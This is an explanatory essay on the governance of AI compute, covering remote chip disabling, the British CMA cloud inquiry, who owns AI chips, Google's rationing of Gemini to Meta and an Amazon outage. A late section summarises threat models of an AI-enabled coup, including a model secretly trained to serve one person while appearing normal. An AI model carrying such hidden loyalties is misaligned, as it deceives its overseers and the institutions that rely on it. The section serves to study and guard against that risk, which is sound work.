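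The power to disable chips remotely would be easy to abuse. An order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 can't stop a European company from running an open-weight model on its own servers, but if those servers needed American licences to run, the US government could shut them down too. Ansari considers remote disabling politically speculative for this reason. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which many proposals take as a model, inspects nuclear sites with the host countries' consent and can't switch off a reactor.

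The FlexHEG designers propose building the supervising processor from published designs, so that buyers could look for hidden functions. This would address Reber's complaint about secrecy, but buyers would still have to trust that the factory had followed the design.

### Other suppliers and old chips

Customers who distrust controlled chips may buy from other suppliers. A game-theory study that Ansari cites found that very strict export controls can backfire by speeding up the rival country's chip industry. For now, buyers have few good alternatives because few companies can make advanced chips. If the countries that host those companies required the same controls, buyers couldn't avoid them by switching suppliers. But China is investing heavily in its own production.

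Ansari estimates that manufacturing could become dispersed enough to end this opportunity by about 2032, or 2036 on more optimistic assumptions. New hardware may not arrive in time. Ansari relies on estimates that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years to get enough of the chips into use. Work that began in January 2027 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

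Older chips would become less important in the meantime because new ones would outnumber them. If the world's AI compute grew tenfold in two years, the chips in use at the start would supply at most a tenth of the total by the end. That could still be enough for a dangerous project. The training example uses 29,000 chips, fewer than a tenth of the number of GPUs that Anthropic agreed to rent from SpaceX in May.

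## The British cloud inquiry and the concentration of compute

Controls on AI chips are easier to enforce when a few companies own most of the chips, because officials have fewer owners to inspect. But those companies can also choose whom to serve, and a government can pressure them all fairly easily. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), has spent three years examining how two of them, Amazon and Microsoft, came to dominate general cloud services and why their customers rarely leave.

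### What the inquiry found

The CMA began its inquiry in October 2023, after the communications regulator Ofcom warned that competition in cloud services was weak. The CMA published its conclusions on 31 July 2025, according to its *Cloud services market investigation*. British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. That year, Amazon and Microsoft each had about a third of the market, and Google, the third-largest provider, had 5 to 10 per cent, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Must Face Tougher UK Antitrust Probe, CMA Says*. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) puts Amazon's and Microsoft's shares at up to 40 per cent each.

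Large market shares matter more when customers cannot easily leave. The inquiry found that switching was extremely rare and that few small and medium-sized customers used more than one provider, according to Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions* (2026). Databases, security settings and other services differ between providers, so a customer may have to rewrite software and retrain staff before moving. OVHcloud, a French competitor, told the CMA that such technical differences were the most important obstacle, according to Kirkwood's *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (2026).

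Providers also charge "egress fees" when customers move data out. At an assumed 9 cents per gigabyte, a developer would pay $180 to move the two-terabyte weights of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example. A business moving a petabyte of records (a million gigabytes) would pay $90,000. The fees are a bigger obstacle for a business with large archives than for a developer moving a finished model. The developer's main difficulty would be finding enough chips elsewhere and adapting its software to them.

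The inquiry's other main complaint was about how Microsoft prices its software. Microsoft charges Amazon and Google much higher wholesale prices for some of its key business programs than it charges customers who run them on Azure. A company that depends on those programs therefore has a financial reason to choose Azure, even if it would otherwise prefer another cloud.

Microsoft responded that the CMA "misses the mark again", called the market dynamic and competitive, and objected that the recommendations left out Google, one of the fastest-growing providers. Amazon called the proposed action "unwarranted" and warned that it could make Britain a global outlier when businesses needed predictable regulation. Google, the competitor most likely to benefit, wanted swift action.

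Spending had risen by nearly 30 per cent a year since 2020, so Microsoft is right that the market is growing fast. That growth doesn't rule out lock-in, because providers can compete hard for new customers while existing ones find it too expensive to leave.

### What the authority has done since

The inquiry recommended that the CMA's board consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services. This designation, created by a 2024 law, lets the CMA impose binding rules on how a company behaves. On 25 March 2026 the board decided not to open investigations into designating the two companies for the time being, and the CMA announced this on 31 March. The CMA's chair, Doug Gurr, who once ran Amazon's British business, took no part in the decision.

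Instead, the two companies offered to waive egress fees for at least 180 days for customers switching provider and to lower them for customers using several clouds. They also offered to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. The CMA said it was not yet clear how much these steps would help. It also expected AI programming agents to reduce some of the work of moving software between clouds.

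Lawyers disagreed about the decision. Steptoe, a law firm, welcomed the CMA's change "from ball-breaker to deal-maker", while Mondaq asked whether the regulator was underusing its new powers. The voluntary route was probably quicker, since an investigation can take nine months before any rules follow. Computer Weekly reported that Amazon also wrote its promises into an addendum for British customers, which should make them harder to abandon. But the CMA would still have to open an investigation before it could impose anything the companies refused to offer.

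The CMA saw no material progress on Microsoft's software prices, so in May it opened an investigation into the company's business software. On 16 October it proposed to give Microsoft strategic market status in business software. More than a million British organisations use the software, which includes Windows, Office and the Copilot AI assistant. Macfarlanes' *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026) explains that the designation would let the CMA act on how Microsoft licenses its programs for use on competing clouds. The regulator also plans to examine whether other AI assistants can compete fairly with Copilot.

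Microsoft disagrees with the proposal and says all its products, including Copilot, are "open and interoperable", according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip*. The CMA must make its final decision by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026).

Also in October, the CMA reported that Amazon and Microsoft had made some of the promised cloud changes but could do more. It kept open the possibility of a formal cloud investigation. In November it asked for evidence on two technical obstacles to using several clouds, according to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026). One was identity and access management, the settings that control which people and programs can use a customer's machines. The other was Kubernetes, widely used software for running applications across many servers. Responses were due on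 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026).

Sixteen months after the inquiry ended, the CMA had imposed no binding rules on either company's cloud business. The European Commission has been investigating the same two clouds under its Digital Markets Act. A company it designates as a "gatekeeper" has six months to comply with the Act, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA announces actions on business software and cloud services*.

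### Who owns the world's AI chips

The British market shares measure spending on all cloud services, including ordinary websites and databases. For AI compute specifically, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, equivalent to roughly five million Nvidia H100s. Not all of this compute is for rent, because Meta has no cloud business and the others use some of their chips for their own models and products.

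The companies that own the most chips are often not the ones that train the best-known models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | H100 equivalents in use | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Rented, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Its parent company |
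| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Rented, chiefly from Amazon and Google at that time |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Its parent company, with some rented |
| SpaceX's AI division | 0.62 million | Mostly its own |

Together they were using about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, or roughly 31 per cent of the 20 million that manufacturers had sold by then. The individual figures are uncertain, and Google DeepMind's could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on company disclosures and outside analysts and does not count chips smuggled into China. The estimates are still good enough to show that OpenAI and Anthropic depend heavily on machines that other companies own.

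### Where the chips are

Location also affects who can regulate the chips. For *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Vili Lehdonvirta, Boxi Wu and Zoe Hawkins, then at Oxford, surveyed the data-centre regions of the largest American and Chinese cloud companies and recorded which regions offered GPUs for rent, and which types.

They divided countries into three groups. "Compute North" countries hosted powerful chips suitable for training advanced models, while "Compute South" countries had chips better suited to inference. All but about 30 countries were "Compute Desert" countries, with no GPUs for rent from these companies.

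Lehdonvirta and colleagues infer that a Compute North government could set conditions on how developers train models within its borders. A Compute South government would have more influence over which finished models run there. A Compute Desert government would have to regulate AI in other ways, for example by restricting what companies can sell to its citizens.

The survey counted regions, not chips, so it could not measure how much compute each country had. It also left out data centres that companies keep for their own use. A government's power over a local data centre is mostly the power to shut systems down. Malaysia could order an American company to shut down a model hosted in Malaysia, but it could hardly make the company keep the model running if the US government had ordered a shutdown.

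### Google's limits on Meta

Even a very large customer can run short of compute. On 28 June 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Google had told Meta around March that it could not supply as much access to its Gemini AI models as Meta wanted to buy. The shortfall reportedly delayed some of Meta's internal projects, and Meta asked its staff to use AI more sparingly. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and both companies declined to comment to the *Financial Times* (Sultan, 2026, *Google limits Meta’s use of its Gemini AI models, FT reports*).

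The evidence suggests that Google limited Meta because computing power was short, although Google might also have had a motive to hold Meta back, since the two compete in advertising and AI. Google limited several other customers too, and Meta was reportedly affected most because it had asked for an exceptional amount. Nusca (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in April, "We are compute-constrained in the near term," and said that cloud revenue would otherwise have been higher.

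Google's own AI researchers also had to wait for chips, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026), and the company has been renting extra capacity from SpaceX. If Google had only wanted to hurt Meta, it would have had little reason to turn down business from other customers or make its own staff wait.

A shortage explains why Google had to ration Gemini, but it doesn't determine who should have received less. Neither company has published the rule Google used to divide the supply. When chips are scarce, a provider can favour its own models or a preferred customer without cancelling anyone's contract, and the customers who lose out may have no way to tell.

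Meta had been using Gemini to find scams and harmful posts because it outperformed Meta's older Llama models at this. Meta has since moved more of that work to its newer model, Muse Spark, according to Quartz (2026). Few other customers could replace a supplier's model with one of their own.

### An outage at Amazon

Concentration also lets a single fault interrupt many services. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, a failure at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia took down the AI search service Perplexity, along with Snapchat, Signal and many others.

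Amazon later explained that two copies of an automatic program had interfered with each other. The program maintained the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services depend on. One copy was running late and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old set as out of date, which left no addresses. Engineers restored the database in under three hours, but the failure had also disrupted the systems that start new servers. Amazon's services took about 15 hours in total to return to normal.

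The fault did not involve AI chips, and Perplexity did not cause it. A company can protect itself by keeping a working copy of its service with another provider, which is one reason the CMA wants it to be easier to use several clouds. This protection is expensive for AI, since a spare copy of the trillion-parameter model costs about $46,000 a month.

### From few suppliers to control

The argument that concentrated compute gives its owners too much power has five steps:

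1. An AI service with millions of users needs more chips than most developers own.
2. A few companies own most of the chips and can refuse or suspend customers.
3. A developer that loses its suppliers cannot quickly replace them.
4. Governments can give those companies orders.
5. A few companies, and the governments with authority over them, can therefore decide which AI systems stay widely available.

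Supporters of compute governance start from much the same facts. If five companies own 71 per cent of the chips, officials can reach most of the world's supply by dealing with those five, whether they want to stop a dangerous model or silence a developer that has criticised them.

The evidence about ownership is strong for OpenAI and Anthropic, but the argument applies less to Google, which owns its chips. The claim that lost suppliers are hard to replace depends on how many a developer loses. At the end of 2025, owners outside the five largest held about 5.8 million H100 equivalents in total. If all five had refused to serve Anthropic, it would have needed a fifth of that remaining capacity, and much of the capacity belonged to Chinese companies or was already in use. Losing one supplier would be much less serious, because Anthropic uses several.

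The five are also unlikely to refuse together voluntarily. They compete, and each would lose revenue by turning away a large customer. A joint refusal would more likely come from a government order or from fear of losing government contracts. The Pentagon's threat in February 2026 to stop its contractors from doing business with Anthropic could have had that effect if the cloud companies had taken it literally.

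However, a government doesn't always need the cloud companies to shut down a model. The US order of June 2026 removed Fable 5 from every host through a single letter to its developer. Concentrated hosting adds more to the US government's power when a foreign developer rents American machines, or when a developer has published its model's weights.

The conclusion also concerns whether a model can be widely available, not whether it can exist at all, since no group of companies controls every small cluster that could run a copy. But a model that only a few hundred people can use has little commercial or political influence.

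### The fear of an AI-assisted coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar raise a more extreme worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), that a small group could use AI to take over a country. Anyone seizing power has so far needed soldiers, officials and other workers to cooperate, and those people could refuse. If AI could do their jobs, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate.

Davidson and colleagues describe three main ways this could happen. A head of state might openly replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company might secretly train a model to serve them, so that it appeared normal while other institutions came to depend on it. Or one group might have exclusive access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at weapons design, hacking or political strategy.

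Compute matters most when one group has exclusive access, because the number of chips limits how much AI work the group can do. If OpenAI had used all of its estimated compute at the end of 2025 for inference, it could have run roughly 54,000 copies of the trillion-parameter model, each handling many tasks at once. A group with that much compute could do a lot of planning, hacking or research before others noticed. If it also controlled the main cloud companies, it could deny its opponents the compute they needed to respond.

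Such a plot could be harder for a developer that rents its chips, because the cloud company could cut off its access. But the company would first have to find out about the plot. A conspirator who ran both the cloud and the model would not face this check.

The scenario requires much more than chips. The group would need AI that could replace soldiers and officials, and a way to get it into the army or the government. If the takeover were gradual, courts, legislatures and rival companies would have time to react. Compute is therefore only one place to guard against a coup. Davidson and colleagues also want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, check models for secret loyalties, and share access to powerful systems with several institutions.

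### Remedies and their costs

Making it easier to switch providers is the mildest remedy, and Amazon and Microsoft have already accepted part of it. It protects customers from high prices and lets them leave a provider that treats them badly. But common standards take engineering work and may make it harder for a provider to offer something new. Easier switching also doesn't add chips, so it helps customers little when every provider is full.

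Governments could build public compute for universities, small companies and public services. Renting 10,000 H100s at $2 an hour would cost about $175 million a year, and they could run about 312 copies of the trillion-parameter model. That could keep hospitals' AI services going in an emergency or let researchers study models that companies no longer offer. It is still less than 1 per cent of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Users would still depend on the large clouds if the government rented the chips from them, as Britain plans to do for much of its research computing, and would depend on the government if it owned the chips, because it could then cut them off itself.

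A legal duty to serve all customers on equal terms, like the duties that many countries place on telephone companies, would address favouritism more directly. The duty would need exceptions for dangerous customers, and providers could use those exceptions to exclude others. It would also have to define fair treatment in a shortage. If three customers want 60,000, 30,000 and 10,000 chips but the provider has only 80,000, cutting every request by a fifth gives them 48,000, 24,000 and 8,000. Meeting the two smaller requests in full leaves the largest customer with 40,000. Both rules are defensible, but the second would have treated a customer like Meta much more harshly. Publishing the rule in advance would at least make favouritism harder.

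Due process before a suspension would mean giving the customer notice, reasons and a chance to appeal to someone independent. Nayara Energy could have used such an appeal against Microsoft. The process would delay the suspension, which would be dangerous if the customer's agents were attacking other companies. In an emergency, a provider could instead suspend first and justify its decision to a reviewer within a day or two. Such a rule would be a small burden on honest providers. It would not by itself protect customers from a government order, because the provider would have to obey the order whatever its contract said.

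The most drastic remedy is to separate cloud companies from companies that develop models. A cloud company without its own model would have less reason to withhold computing power from other companies' models. But Google DeepMind uses roughly a third of the compute that Google owns, so a split would mean dividing up data centres and writing contracts for work that one company now does internally. The people who design Google's chips could also end up working less closely with those who use them. A separate cloud company could still favour its largest customer, and it would be just as exposed to government pressure.

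Amazon's warning about predictable regulation has some merit here. Google plans to spend $40 billion on three new data centres in Texas. If the threat of a break-up discouraged such projects, the shortage would last longer and the companies that already own chips would gain more power over their customers. Published rationing rules and quick appeals carry much less of that risk, because they don't take away a provider's income from the chips it builds.
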